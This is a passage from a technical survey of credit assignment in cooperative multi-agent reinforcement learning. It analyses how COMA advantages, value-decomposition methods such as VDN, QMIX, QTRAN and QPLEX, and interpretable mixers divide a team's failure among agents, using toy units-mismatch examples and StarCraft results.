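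The 2020 benchmark attributes COMA's poor results to very high variance in the counterfactual advantage, which is surprising because a baseline is meant to reduce variance. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) partly explains this result. It proves that COMA's baseline removes the part of the excess variance that grows with the number of agents. The remaining variance comes from the agent's own exploration, and it can be very large when a single agent's action can rescue or ruin the outcome.

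The Extractor is in that situation. In the table of updates above, COMA's column has a variance of about 0.063, compared with 0.020 for the column without a baseline. Nearly all of COMA's variance comes from the few runs in which the Extractor writes imperial. Kuba and colleagues derive the baseline that minimizes variance. This baseline gives more weight to actions the agent rarely takes, and it would cut the variance in this example to 0.005. It also improved COMA's performance in their StarCraft tests.

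Zhao and Xie mention another explanation, relative overgeneralization, in which agents prefer a mediocre action because it does well with teammates who are still exploring. The 2020 benchmark includes a two-player game that tests for this. Each player has three actions. Both earn 2 if they both choose the middle one and 10 if they choose opposite outer ones, but they receive a penalty if they choose the same outer one. Any other combination earns 0. With a penalty of 25, an outer action earns −5 on average with a teammate who chooses at random, while the middle action earns 0.67. All nine algorithms earned only about 2 per round, so relative overgeneralization alone cannot explain why COMA does worse than algorithms such as QMIX and MAPPO.

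### Habit as the standard of blame

The advantage might still work as a blame score despite COMA's weak training record, because much of the difficulty in training comes from noisy updates and imperfect critics. Neither arises in the units example, where the table gives the exact value of every combination.

In the failed run, the Extractor wrote metric and the Calculator assumed imperial. If the Extractor had resampled its action while the Calculator still assumed imperial, the team would have scored 1 with probability 0.1, so the Extractor's advantage is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. If the Calculator had resampled its action while the Extractor still wrote metric, the team would have scored 1 with probability 0.8, so the Calculator's advantage is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8.

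| Extractor, Calculator | Team's score | Extractor's advantage | Calculator's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric, metric | 1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Metric, imperial | 0 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Imperial, metric | 0 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Imperial, imperial | 1 | +0.9 | +0.8 |

COMA thus gives the Calculator eight times as much blame as the Extractor. This has some merit, because the team usually uses metric, the Calculator departed from that practice, and people often explain an accident by whatever was unusual that day. Unlike the difference reward, the advantage also takes the agents' habits into account without anyone having to choose a default.

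Now suppose the Calculator always assumes imperial. Drawing its action again would still give imperial, so its baseline is 0 and its advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. The Extractor's score is still −0.1. The team now fails in 90% of runs instead of 26%, and COMA assigns all the blame to the Extractor, whose behaviour has not changed. If the Extractor also wrote metric every time, the team would fail in every run and COMA would assign no blame to either agent.

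This follows directly from the definition. The average of an agent's advantage over its own policy, with the others' actions fixed, is

Σₐ πᵢ(*a*) *A*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *u*₋ᵢ) = Σₐ πᵢ(*a*) *Q*(*s*, *a*, *u*₋ᵢ) − Σₐ πᵢ(*a*) *Q*(*s*, *a*, *u*₋ᵢ) = 0.

Each agent's scores therefore average to zero over many runs, apart from sampling noise and errors in the critic, however well or badly the agent performs. This means a developer can't use the averages to find the weakest member of the team.

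The size of a single score also depends on habit. Rearranging the formula gives

*A*ᵢ(*s*, *u*) = Σₐ πᵢ(*a*) [*Q*(*s*, *u*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*, *u*₋ᵢ)],

and the term for the action that the agent actually took is zero. If the agent takes that action with probability *p*, the other terms have a total weight of only 1 − *p*. A mistake that an agent makes 99% of the time can therefore cost it at most a hundredth of the difference between that action and the best alternative. An agent that makes the same mistake every time receives no blame at all. COMA measures departures from habit, and an incompetent agent may never depart from its habits.

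The blame then tends to fall on agents whose behaviour varies. If a Writer puts an error into every report and a Checker catches half of the errors, the Checker scores −0.5 each time it misses one, while the Writer scores 0. A language model that always produces its most probable response would also score 0 every time, as would every member of a team made up entirely of such models.

None of this harms COMA as a training signal, since the baseline shifts the scores of all an agent's actions equally. An agent can still unlearn a habitual mistake when it tries something else. If the Calculator assumed imperial 99% of the time, its usual choice would score only −0.01 when the Extractor wrote metric, but switching to metric would score +0.99. Foerster and colleagues made sure that agents tried alternatives by giving every action a minimum probability during training. An agent that never varies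 its action learns nothing with any baseline, because its experience contains no alternatives.

The freedom to choose a baseline makes the scores even harder to use for assigning blame. Any baseline that does not depend on the agent's own action leaves the expected update unchanged, so the theory of training does not determine how good an action must be to score zero. Kuba and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes three actions, worth 2, 1 and 100, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. COMA's baseline is 11.7, so the most likely action scores −9.7. Their minimum-variance baseline is about 43.7, so the same action scores about −41.7.

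In the units example, changing the baseline shifts most of the blame from the Calculator to the Extractor. With two actions, the minimum-variance baseline swaps the weights, so the Extractor's baseline gives metric a weight of 0.1 and imperial a weight of 0.9. In the failed run, the Extractor's score becomes 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and the Calculator's becomes 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. Both baselines give the same policy gradient on average, but the minimum-variance baseline gives a less noisy estimate. It also has the opposite bias in assigning blame, since it assigns more to habitual actions than to rare mistakes.

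### Fixed teammates, long lists of actions and the critic

COMA changes one agent's action at a time, so changing the baseline's weights does not help with mistakes that agents make together. In the game where two players can earn 2 by both choosing the middle action or 10 by choosing opposite outer actions, suppose each player chooses the middle action 90% of the time. When both choose it, a change by either player alone would have lowered the team's reward to 0. Each player's baseline is therefore 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and its advantage is 2 − 1.8 = +0.2. COMA gives both players credit even though together they could have earned 8 more points. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection about training in *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the updates may not lead to an optimal joint policy because the baseline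 starts from the current joint action rather than the best one.

Zhao and Xie address this by redrawing several agents' actions at once. The critic can then account for joint changes, but it still samples them from the agents' current policies. In the same game with a fine of 25, redrawing both players' actions gives a baseline of about 1.55, because the players rarely choose opposite outer actions. Both would still receive a positive score for playing safe.

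The proof that the baseline does not bias the gradient also assumes that the agents choose independently at each step. When language-model agents take turns, a later message may reply to an earlier one, so holding it fixed would make the earlier agent's baseline depend on that agent's own choice. Each turn then has to count as a separate step, and the critic has to predict how the rest of the conversation would go.

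COMA's critic also needs one output for each possible action, so the list of actions must be short. A StarCraft unit meets this requirement because it can only move in a few directions or attack one of a few enemies, but a language model has too many possible messages. For continuous actions, Foerster and colleagues suggest estimating the average from random samples. A developer could do the same for messages by having the model generate several alternatives, though the estimate would be somewhat noisy.

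Even with a short list, the critic's estimates may be wrong for combinations of actions that were rare in training. The Extractor's score of −0.1 depends on the value of both agents choosing imperial, which happens in about 20 of every thousand runs. If the critic estimated that value at 0.5 instead of 1, the Extractor's blame would be halved. The Calculator's score depends on the value of both choosing metric, which happens in about 720 of every thousand. The two scores would look equally precise in a report on the failure.

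COMA's original critic uses the true state of the environment. Amato considers this incorrect when agents observe only part of that state, because the resulting values can be arbitrarily bad. His version of the critic uses the agents' combined histories instead. He adds that state-based critics can still work well in tasks such as StarCraft, where the agents observe nearly everything that matters.

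A developer could try to avoid the problem of habit by averaging over a competent agent's policy instead of the agent's own. The developer would then have to decide what counts as competent, much as they would have to choose a default action. The critic would also need to estimate accurately how well the competent action would have worked. If the Calculator has always assumed imperial units, the training data contain no run in which it assumed metric, so the critic's estimate for the correct choice would be a guess.

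## Value decomposition: splitting a team value into individual values

COMA learns one value for the whole team and computes each agent's score by comparing actions. Value decomposition gives each agent its own value function *Q*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ), which depends only on that agent's history and action. A formula combines these values into a prediction of the team's value, written *Q*ₜₒₜ. Because every agent has a value for every action, a developer might read these values as shares of the team's success or failure.

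The methods in this family use Q-learning. An agent estimates the value of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate, rather than following a separate policy. It also takes some random actions to explore.

### The individual-global-max condition

A large team has too many joint actions to compare them all, and a deployed agent can't see what its teammates see. Both difficulties disappear if the agents' individually best actions always add up to the team's best joint action:

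arg max *Q*ₜₒₜ(*h*, *u*) = (arg max *Q*₁(*h*₁, *u*₁), …, arg max *Q*ₙ(*h*ₙ, *u*ₙ)),

where "arg max" means the action with the highest value. Kyunghwan Son and colleagues named this the individual-global-max condition in 2019. When it holds, each agent compares only its own actions.

The condition concerns only which action has the highest value. It does not restrict how far apart an agent's values are or how they compare with another agent's.

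### VDN: adding the individual values

The value-decomposition network (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues uses the simplest formula that meets the condition, a sum:

*Q*ₜₒₜ(*h*, *u*) = *Q*₁(*h*₁, *u*₁) + … + *Q*ₙ(*h*ₙ, *u*ₙ).

Each term depends on one agent's action, so the sum is largest when every agent maximizes its own term. The trainer adjusts all the agents' networks together to reduce the loss

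(*r* + γ max *Q*ₜₒₜ(*h*′, *u*′) − *Q*ₜₒₜ(*h*, *u*))²,

where *h*′ stands for the histories one step later and the maximum runs over the next joint action *u*′. The first two terms form the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value that the model predicts for the next step. Only the team's reward *r* appears in it. No agent has a reward of its own, and Sunehag and colleagues do not require an individual value to be the expected return for any particular reward.

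Sunehag and colleagues motivate treating the team's value as a sum of individual values with games in which the reward is itself a sum, for example when each player observes its own goals but not its teammate's. Even then, the team's value is only approximately additive, because one player's future goals depend partly on what the other does. They expected each player's future reward to depend mostly on its own observations and actions. In their two-player maze games, agents trained with value-decomposition networks (VDN) did much better than agents that learned independently or as a single centralized learner.

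A sum cannot represent a task in which the effect of one agent's action depends on another's. Suppose two robots can move a heavy box only if both push:

| | Robot 2 pushes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 pushes** | 1 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | 0 | 0 |

If the team value is a sum of individual values, Robot 1's decision to push must change it by the same amount whatever Robot 2 does. In the table, Robot 1's push adds 1 if Robot 2 also pushes and nothing otherwise. If the training data contain all four combinations equally often, the additive model with the smallest squared error predicts 0.75 when both push, 0.25 when one pushes and −0.25 when neither does. All four predictions are wrong, but the highest is still for both robots pushing, so both learn to push.

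### QMIX: any formula that never decreases

Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced QMIX in 2018. It replaces the sum with a neural network *f*, whose weights depend on the state *s*:

*Q*ₜₒₜ(*s*, *h*, *u*) = *f*ₛ(*Q*₁(*h*₁, *u*₁), …, *Q*ₙ(*h*ₙ, *u*ₙ)), with ∂*f*ₛ/∂*Q*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent.

The inequality makes the mixing monotonic, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. This is enough to satisfy the individual-global-max condition, since an agent that switches to its own highest-valued action can't reduce *Q*ₜₒₜ. The loss has the same form as VDN's.

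QMIX can represent the box task. If each robot's value is 1 for pushing and 0 for waiting, a mixing function that takes the smaller of the two robots' values reproduces the table.

Monotonic mixing cannot represent the units example. If the Extractor's value for metric is at least as high as its value for imperial, then the team value for metric must also be at least as high, whatever the Calculator assumes. But when the Calculator assumes imperial, metric scores 0 and imperial scores 1. If the Extractor's value for imperial is higher, the same problem arises when the Calculator assumes metric.

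The failure can affect behaviour as well as predictions. On data that contain all four combinations equally often, several monotonic fits tie for the smallest squared error. One of them predicts 0 when the Extractor writes imperial and the Calculator assumes metric, and 2/3 for the other three combinations. This fit requires the Extractor's individual value to be higher for metric and the Calculator's to be higher for imperial. If each agent then takes the action with its highest individual value, they repeat the failed run.

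### QTRAN and QPLEX: keeping only the condition itself

Monotonic mixing guarantees the individual-global-max condition but cannot represent many team value functions that satisfy it. QTRAN and QPLEX aim to represent all functions that do.

QTRAN, which Son and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns an unrestricted team value *Q*(*s*, *u*) alongside the individual values. Write *ū* for the joint action in which every agent takes its own best action. QTRAN requires

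Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *u*ᵢ) + *V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, *u*) = 0 if *u* = *ū*, and ≥ 0 for every other *u*.

Here *V*(*s*) is a correction that closes the gap between the sum and the team value at *ū*. The sum therefore has to be right only for the joint action the agents would choose, and elsewhere it need only be high enough. The training loss is the squared error of *Q*(*s*, *u*) plus a penalty for violating the equality and another for violating the inequality. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) points out that because these are only penalties, QTRAN loses the strict guarantee in practice.

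QPLEX builds the guarantee into the network. Leaving out a rescaling step, its formula is

*Q*ₜₒₜ = Σᵢ *V*ᵢ + Σᵢ λᵢ(*s*, *u*) (*Q*ᵢ − *V*ᵢ), with λᵢ > 0,

where *V*ᵢ is the value of agent *i*'s best action. Each bracket is zero if the agent takes its best action and negative otherwise, so *Q*ₜₒₜ is highest when every agent does so. The weights λᵢ can depend on the whole joint action, which lets QPLEX treat the same individual choice as harmless in one combination and disastrous in another. Its loss again has the same form as VDN's.

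The units example is difficult even for these two methods, because it has two equally good solutions. QPLEX can predict exactly 1 both when the agents choose metric and when they choose imperial only if all the brackets are zero, and it then predicts 1 for the mismatches too. It can approximate the correct values as closely as one likes by making some of the weights very small. QTRAN can store the correct table in *Q*(*s*, *u*), but its conditions then force each agent to value metric and imperial equally, so the agents have no reason to make matching choices.

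Both methods could represent the table if there were no tie. For example, if the team scored 0.9 instead of 1 when both agents used imperial, both methods would lead the agents to choose metric. QMIX still could not represent the table.

### The difference reward inside an additive fit

Wang, Ren and colleagues worked out what VDN's individual values are when the additive model fits the data as well as it can. They treat training as a series of least-squares fits, each of which uses the previous fit to compute its targets. If every agent sees the full state, one round gives

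*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *u*ᵢ) = E[*y* | *s*, *u*ᵢ] − ((*n* − 1)/*n*) E[*y* | *s*] + *w*ᵢ(*s*).

Here *y* is the target, and E is an average over the recorded data. The first term is the average of *y* when agent *i* took the action *u*ᵢ, whatever its teammates did. The second is a fraction of the average of *y* over all actions. The last term, *w*ᵢ, is arbitrary, except that it must add up to zero across all the agents.

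Wang, Ren and colleagues describe this as implicit counterfactual credit assignment. Apart from the fraction and the arbitrary term, the formula compares an action with the agent's average behaviour in the data, as the aristocrat utility and COMA do. But those methods hold the teammates' actions fixed as they were in one run, whereas the additive fit averages over all their actions in the data.

If every joint action earned a reward of 1, value decomposition would give each of *n* agents a value of 1/*n*, so that the individual values add up to the team's value. COMA would give each agent an advantage of 0. The constant 1/*n* makes no difference to a policy gradient, but without it Q-learning would predict the wrong total.

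The result assumes that the agents in the data chose their actions independently and tried every action, and that each agent's observation is enough to identify the state. Wang, Ren and colleagues think it unlikely that a general formula exists without any such assumptions. A conversation between language-model agents usually violates both assumptions, because later messages respond to earlier ones and each agent reads only part of the record.

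Independence matters even in the units example. Suppose the agents' units matched in every recorded run. Adding 5 to the Extractor's value for metric and subtracting 5 from the Calculator's value for metric would then raise the prediction for the failed combination by 5 without changing the prediction for any recorded run.

Under the stated policies, however, the two agents choose independently. The next table applies the formula with *w*ᵢ set to zero. The effect in the last column is the average score after the action minus the overall average of 0.74.

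| Action | Team's average score after it | Individual value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor writes metric | 0.8 | 0.43 | +0.06 |
| Extractor writes imperial | 0.2 | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| Calculator assumes metric | 0.9 | 0.53 | +0.16 |
| Calculator assumes imperial | 0.1 | −0.27 | −0.64 |

In the failed run, the Extractor's value is 0.43 and the Calculator's is −0.27. They add up to a predicted score of 0.16, but the team scored 0.

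### The same team value, different individual values

Those two numbers seem to show that the Calculator is at fault, but they depend on having set *w*ᵢ to zero. Suppose we subtract 0.7 from both of the Extractor's values and add 0.7 to both of the Calculator's. In the failed run, the Extractor now has −0.27 and the Calculator has 0.43, so the two have exchanged scores. Every sum is the same as before, so the loss is the same, and each agent still prefers metric. Nothing in the training data favours one version over the other. In practice, which version training produces depends on factors such as the networks' starting weights.

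The effects in the last column avoid this problem, because subtracting an agent's average cancels any constant added to all of its values. The effects are +0.06 for the Extractor and −0.64 for the Calculator. But each agent's effects average to zero over the data, as COMA's advantages do, so they cannot be used to identify the weakest member of the team.

Subtracting an average is not enough for QMIX. If all of an agent's values are multiplied by ten, or passed through any other increasing function, the mixing network can be changed to undo it, leaving *Q*ₜₒₜ and every agent's choices the same. A gap of 2 between the values of one agent's actions may therefore matter less to the team than a gap of 0.1 between the values of another's.

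The formulas with the widest range leave even less information in the individual values. In the version of the units example where two imperial choices score 0.9, QTRAN's inequality lets the two agents' values for imperial fall below their values for metric by at most 0.1 in total. In the failed run, the Calculator's choice of imperial lowered the team's score by a whole point, but its individual values can reflect at most 0.1 of that loss. In QPLEX, the gap can be any size, because halving the weight λᵢ offsets doubling the gap. QTRAN stores the information that a mismatch fails in the unrestricted team value, while QPLEX stores it largely in the weights.

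A developer could try to recover credit from *Q*ₜₒₜ by changing one agent's action and recomputing the total. This uses the model as a critic, as COMA does, and again requires a default action or an average for comparison.

### How the training data change the scores

The additive fit also depends on how often each combination of actions appears in the data. The table compares a fit to uniform data, in which all four combinations are equally common, with a fit to data from the agents' stated policies.

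| Extractor, Calculator | Team's score | Additive fit, uniform data | Additive fit, stated policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric, metric | 1 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| Metric, imperial | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Imperial, metric | 0 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Imperial, imperial | 1 | 0.5 | −0.44 |

On uniform data, each action succeeds half the time, so every action by either agent has an effect of zero and the model explains none of the variation in the team's score. On data from the stated policies, it explains about 70% of the variation, because metric usually succeeds. But it predicts a score of −0.44 for the rare runs in which both agents use imperial, even though those runs succeed.

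For the failed run, the second fit gives 0.74 (the average) + 0.06 (the Extractor) − 0.64 (the Calculator) = 0.16. The remaining −0.16 is the interaction term, which an additive model cannot assign to either agent. On uniform data, the interaction term accounts for the whole shortfall of 0.5.

The additive fit gives the Extractor +0.06 in the failed run because metric is the better choice given the Calculator's usual behaviour. COMA gave it −0.1 because switching to imperial would have helped, given what the Calculator assumed in that run. A developer may well prefer the additive score, since the Extractor had no information about what the Calculator would assume. But that score depends on how often the Calculator assumes each unit. If the Calculator assumed metric in 20% of runs instead of 80%, the Extractor's effect for writing metric would be −0.06 and the Calculator's effect for assuming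 imperial would be −0.16, although the failed run would be identical.

*Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) likewise describes VDN's credit as depending on how well an agent's state and action predict the team's return. An agent's state and action can predict a high return without contributing to it. For example, if only one agent can see that today's document is easy, its individual value may be high even if it does nothing useful.

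The training data may also differ from the behaviour of the deployed team. In the *SHAQ* experiments (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021), the agents began by acting entirely at random and gradually reduced their random actions to 5%, while the trainer drew on up to 5,000 stored episodes. If two agents in the units example started this way, their effects would be near zero at first and would change once they settled into habits.

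In longer tasks, a poor fit can make the values unstable, because each round of training uses the model's own predictions as targets. Wang, Ren and colleagues built a task with two agents, two states and two actions each. On uniform data with a discount factor above 0.8, the additive fit's values grow without limit from any starting point, and VDN's values also diverged in their experiment. Training was stable when the agents collected new data with their current policies and took random actions only 10% or 1% of the time. Wang, Ren and colleagues also prove that, with little enough exploration, the additive method has at least one stable solution that leads to the best policy.

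They found a related pattern on nine StarCraft maps when they trained new agents on recordings of a different team's learning process. VDN performed poorly, while QTRAN and QPLEX performed much better. In theory, a method that can represent every case compatible with the individual-global-max condition converges to the correct team value from any data that include every joint action, provided that each agent's observation identifies the state. *Q*ₜₒₜ therefore depends less on how the data were collected, but the individual values remain as loosely determined as before.

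### Individual values in StarCraft battles

Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at the values that trained agents assigned during StarCraft battles. Their own method, SHAQ, learns a sum in which an agent's term has a different weight when that agent does not take its best action. They designed it to approximate the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the members of a group.

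To see how the methods scored mistakes, they made the agents act at random 80% of the time. On a map with three stalkers and five zealots against three stalkers and six zealots, they compared agents that fought with agents that ran away:

| Method | Agent that left the battle | Agents that fought |
|---|---|---|
| SHAQ | near zero | almost equal to each other |
| VDN | near zero | low |
| QMIX | highest | lowest |

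Wang, Gu and colleagues found QPLEX's values hard to interpret. Surprisingly, when the agents took their best actions, both QMIX and QPLEX gave the lowest value to the agent that was kiting (drawing enemies away while staying out of their reach), which the researchers regard as an important job. On a much simpler map with three marines, all the methods gave the three agents nearly equal values when they played well.

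The inventors of a competing method selected these single moments, and each method appears in a different battle, so the examples cannot show how often QMIX ranks agents in this way. But one such case is enough to show that QMIX agents can win battles without their values ranking them by contribution. One would expect this from the formula, since training only requires running away to have the right rank among that agent's own options. For a badly damaged unit, running away may even be the best option.

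SHAQ's more sensible rankings also call for some caution. In its theory, all agents receive equal shares of the team's value whenever they all act optimally, regardless of their roles. Nearly equal values among agents that play well therefore confirm that the method follows its theory, but don't show that the agents contributed equally. A separate test used a game in which eight predators hunt prey and two must cooperate to make a capture. Two predators that made a capture had values of 4.29 and 4.06, two that stood beside prey without capturing it had 3.29 and 3.12, and two that were far away had 2.47 and 2.84. This order is plausible, but an agent close to prey also has better prospects, regardless of what it has contributed so far.

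### Models built to be readable

Some researchers have tried to make the mixing formula itself easier to interpret. Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA²Q*, give every agent and every pair of agents a separate term:

*Q*ₜₒₜ = *f*₀(*s*) + Σᵢ αᵢ *f*ᵢ(*Q*ᵢ) + Σᵢ₍ⱼ αᵢⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ(*Q*ᵢ, *Q*ⱼ).

The last sum counts each pair once. Each *f* is a small neural network, and the positive weights α depend on the state and on summaries of the agents' histories. The loss is the usual squared error plus a term that trains the model to produce these summaries and, for each agent, a map of the parts of its surroundings it attends to. One can plot each *f*ᵢ as a curve and each *f*ᵢⱼ as a heat map. NA²Q matched or beat nine other methods on almost all of 12 StarCraft maps.

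The pair terms can represent a task in which two robots must both push a box, but they cannot represent the units example, because Liu, Zhu and Chen keep all the networks' weights non-negative to satisfy the individual-global-max condition. As in QMIX, *Q*ₜₒₜ therefore never falls when an individual value rises, which leads to the same contradiction.

The division between individual and pair terms is also partly arbitrary. In any state, one could move half of an agent's individual term into one of its pair terms without changing *Q*ₜₒₜ. The agent would then appear to contribute less alone and more through cooperation.

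Most of the evidence that NA²Q's scores are meaningful comes from selected moments. In a foraging game where agents sometimes have to cooperate to collect food, two agents working together had individual credits of 0.02 and 0.03 and a pair credit of 0.10. On a map with three stalkers against five zealots, a kiting agent had a contribution of 1.089, and the two agents that surrounded an enemy had the highest pair contribution.

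Liu and colleagues trained ten models from different random starts and recorded 32 rounds of play with each. The curves for individual contributions were similar across models, with a standard deviation of 0.124. This is useful evidence that the method gives repeatable results, but weaker evidence that the results are correct, since every model could share the same bias. They also note that contributions rise with individual values, as expected, but the non-negative weights guarantee this.

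The agent that had a contribution of 1.089 in the selected moment had a negative contribution in most of the larger sample. Liu and colleagues suggest that kiting caused it to die early, so many of its records came from after its death. Even if this is right, a developer who averaged the scores would conclude that the agent was a burden, although its score in the selected moment would suggest that it was essential.

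NA²Q stops at pairs because the number of possible groups doubles with every additional agent. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, avoid listing the groups. Their method, QCoFr, passes all the individual values, written together as *Q*, through nested fractions:

*Q*ₜₒₜ = Σₖ αₖ *F*ₖ(*Q*), where *F*(*Q*) = 1/(*w*₁·*Q* + 1/(*w*₂·*Q* + … + 1/(*w*_d·*Q*))).

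Each *w*·*Q* is a weighted sum of the individual values, and *d* is the number of levels. Expanding the fractions gives products such as *Q*₃*Q*₄, and Xu, Wu and colleagues interpret the coefficient of each product as the contribution of that group of agents. They consider groups of up to *d* agents, while the number of parameters grows only in proportion to the size of the team. The loss is the usual squared error plus a term that trains a compressed summary of the agents' histories, which helps set the weights αₖ.

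QCoFr won more StarCraft battles than the methods it was compared with on almost all the maps. The evidence about its credit scores is similar to NA²Q's. In a battle of five marines against six, two pairs that concentrated their fire on the same enemy had contributions of 3.884 and 3.339, while a damaged marine that withdrew had 0.552. On a second map, Xu and colleagues followed the scores through several stages of one episode. An agent that drew four enemies away initially had the highest individual score, 1.337, and the scores shifted as other agents took over its role. Scores followed over time are somewhat more convincing than scores from one moment, but these come from only one episode on one map.

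These examples also rely on the researchers' judgement of who deserved credit. Xu and colleagues treat the withdrawing marine's low score as correct because it was not contributing. Yet they say it withdrew to avoid being eliminated early, which might have helped the team later. Wang, Gu and colleagues count QMIX's low score for a kiting agent against the method. Without an independent measure of contribution, researchers can plausibly justify many different rankings.

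The number of levels also affects the answer. In the battle between five marines and six, the highest-scoring groups were pairs with two levels, but mostly larger groups, such as agents 1, 3 and 4, with four levels. The two results come from different moments of play, so the groups may really have changed, but a two-level model could not have identified a group of three in either case. Xu and colleagues set the number of levels separately for each map and found that too many made the agents perform worse.

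When different agents received the same observation, their values were less similar under QCoFr than under VDN or QMIX, where they were almost identical. This comparison suggests that the agents trained with QCoFr had learned more specialized behaviour, but it does not test whether the model gives credit to the right agent.

A direct test of the scores would be to change one agent's action, replay the rest of the episode and check whether the outcome changed by as much as the scores predicted. Moghaddasi ran this test on COMA-style critics and found large errors in critics that predicted the team's return well. Liu et al. and Xu et al. both used the foraging game, a small grid world that should be simple to replay, but neither group reports this test.

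## When individual scores add up to the team's loss

Even if each score passed such a test by matching the change in outcome when a single agent acted differently, a developer could be wrong to read the scores as shares of the failure. Shares must add up to the whole loss, but individually correct scores may add up to more or less. They are sure to add up to the whole loss if the team's reward is additive, with a separate term for each agent.

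### What each method assumes

Difference rewards and COMA don't need additivity for training, since their proofs hold for any team reward. VDN does assume additivity, which Sunehag and colleagues call their main assumption, while QMIX requires only monotonicity.

However, a developer can read these scores as shares of a loss only if they add up to that loss. VDN's values always add up to the model's prediction, but the prediction can differ from the team's actual score, as it did in the failed run of the units example. QMIX's values may not add up even to the prediction. In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) criticize COMA for treating each agent as an independent unit and overlooking how agents' contributions depend on one another.

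### The proof and the remainder

Let *u* be the joint action that the team took, and *c* the joint action in which every agent takes its default action. If the reward is additive, then

*G*(*u*) = *f*₁(*u*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*u*ₙ).

Each difference reward is then *D*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ) − *f*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ), and adding these up for all the agents gives

*D*₁ + … + *D*ₙ = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ) − Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ) = *G*(*u*) − *G*(*c*).

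The right-hand side is how much better or worse the team did than if every agent had taken the default action, and each difference reward is one agent's share of that gain or loss.

If the reward is not additive, a remainder appears. For two agents, A and B, define

*I* = *G*(observed) − *G*(A changed) − *G*(B changed) + *G*(both changed),

where "changed" means that the agent takes its default action. The two difference rewards are *D*_A = *G*(observed) − *G*(A changed) and *D*_B = *G*(observed) − *G*(B changed). Adding them and subtracting *I* cancels the two single changes and leaves

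*D*_A + *D*_B − *I* = *G*(observed) − *G*(both changed).

So *I* is the difference between the sum of the scores and the team's loss. It is zero if the reward is additive. Medical statisticians use the same expression. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* uses it to compare the risk of a disease among people with both of two risk factors, only one, or neither.

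COMA leaves a similar remainder, although it uses averages instead of defaults. In the failed run of the units example, the two agents' advantages add up to −0.1 − 0.8 = −0.9, but the team's advantage was −0.74. The difference of −0.16 is the interaction term that the additive fit could not assign to either agent.

With more agents, the loss can contain terms for pairs, trios and larger groups. An agent's difference reward includes in full every term that involves it, so adding up these rewards counts a pair's term twice and a trio's term three times. If ten checkers all miss an error that any one of them could have caught, each scores −1, and their scores add up to −10, though the team's loss is only 1.

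### Three failures with two agents

In each table below, the top left cell gives the team's score in the failed run, and the other cells give its score if one or both agents had taken their default actions.

In the first example, a Writer puts a wrong figure in a report and a Checker approves the report without reading it. The team fails only if both agents err. The default actions are to write the correct figure and to check the report.

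| | Checker approves unread | Checker checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer gives wrong figure** | 0 | 1 |
| **Writer gives right figure** | 1 | 1 |

Each agent's difference reward is 0 − 1 = −1, and *I* = 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The scores add up to −2, although the team lost only 1. Diseases can have the same structure. *Educational note* gives the example of phenylketonuria, which results from certain genes combined with a diet high in phenylalanine. Neither is enough alone, so removing either one prevents the disease. A score based on single changes would therefore attribute every case to the genes and every case to the diet.

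In the next example, two programmers each write one module of a program that works only if both modules work. Each module contains a bug. The default action for each programmer is to write a working module.

| | Programmer B's module has a bug | Programmer B's module works |
|---|---|---|
| **Programmer A's module has a bug** | 0 | 0 |
| **Programmer A's module works** | 0 | 1 |

Fixing one module does not help while the other is still broken, so both difference rewards are 0, and *I* = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1. The scores add up to 0, although the team's loss is 1. The programmers would also score 0 if the task had been impossible.

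The last failure is the units mismatch, where each agent's default is the other unit.

| | Calculator assumes imperial | Calculator assumes metric |
|---|---|---|
| **Extractor writes metric** | 0 | 1 |
| **Extractor writes imperial** | 1 | 0 |

Each agent's difference reward is −1, as for the Writer and the Checker, but *I* = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Subtracting *I* from the sum of the scores gives 0, because the units still don't match if both agents switch.

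Replacing one action at a time therefore counts the loss from the unchecked report twice and misses the loss from the two bugs. It also gives the Extractor and the Calculator the same scores as the Writer and the Checker, even though neither choice of unit was wrong on its own. Only changing both actions distinguishes these two cases, because a right figure and a careful check lead to success, while swapping both units leads to another failure. To fix these problems, the developer can correct either the Writer or the Checker, must correct both programmers, and must change exactly one of the two agents that use different units.

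A definition that allows only one culprit runs into the same problem. *DCFA* (2026), a method for finding errors in the traces of language-model teams, defines the decisive error as the step whose correction would make the run succeed or, if no single correction would, the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In the unchecked report, two steps fit this definition. In the program with two bugs, correcting any single step leaves the score at 0, so all the steps tie. A score that gave partial credit, such as the share of tests passed, might break the tie.

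*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of agent teams, computes a synergy score for each pair of agents that equals −*I*, the negative of the interaction term. Weinberg interprets a positive score as cooperation and a negative one as interference or redundancy. But if two robots can move a box only by pushing together, and the default is to wait, the score is 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 = −1. If either robot could have moved the box alone, the score is +1. The labels are reversed in both cases, so it is safer to look at the four outcomes directly.

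### The Shapley value

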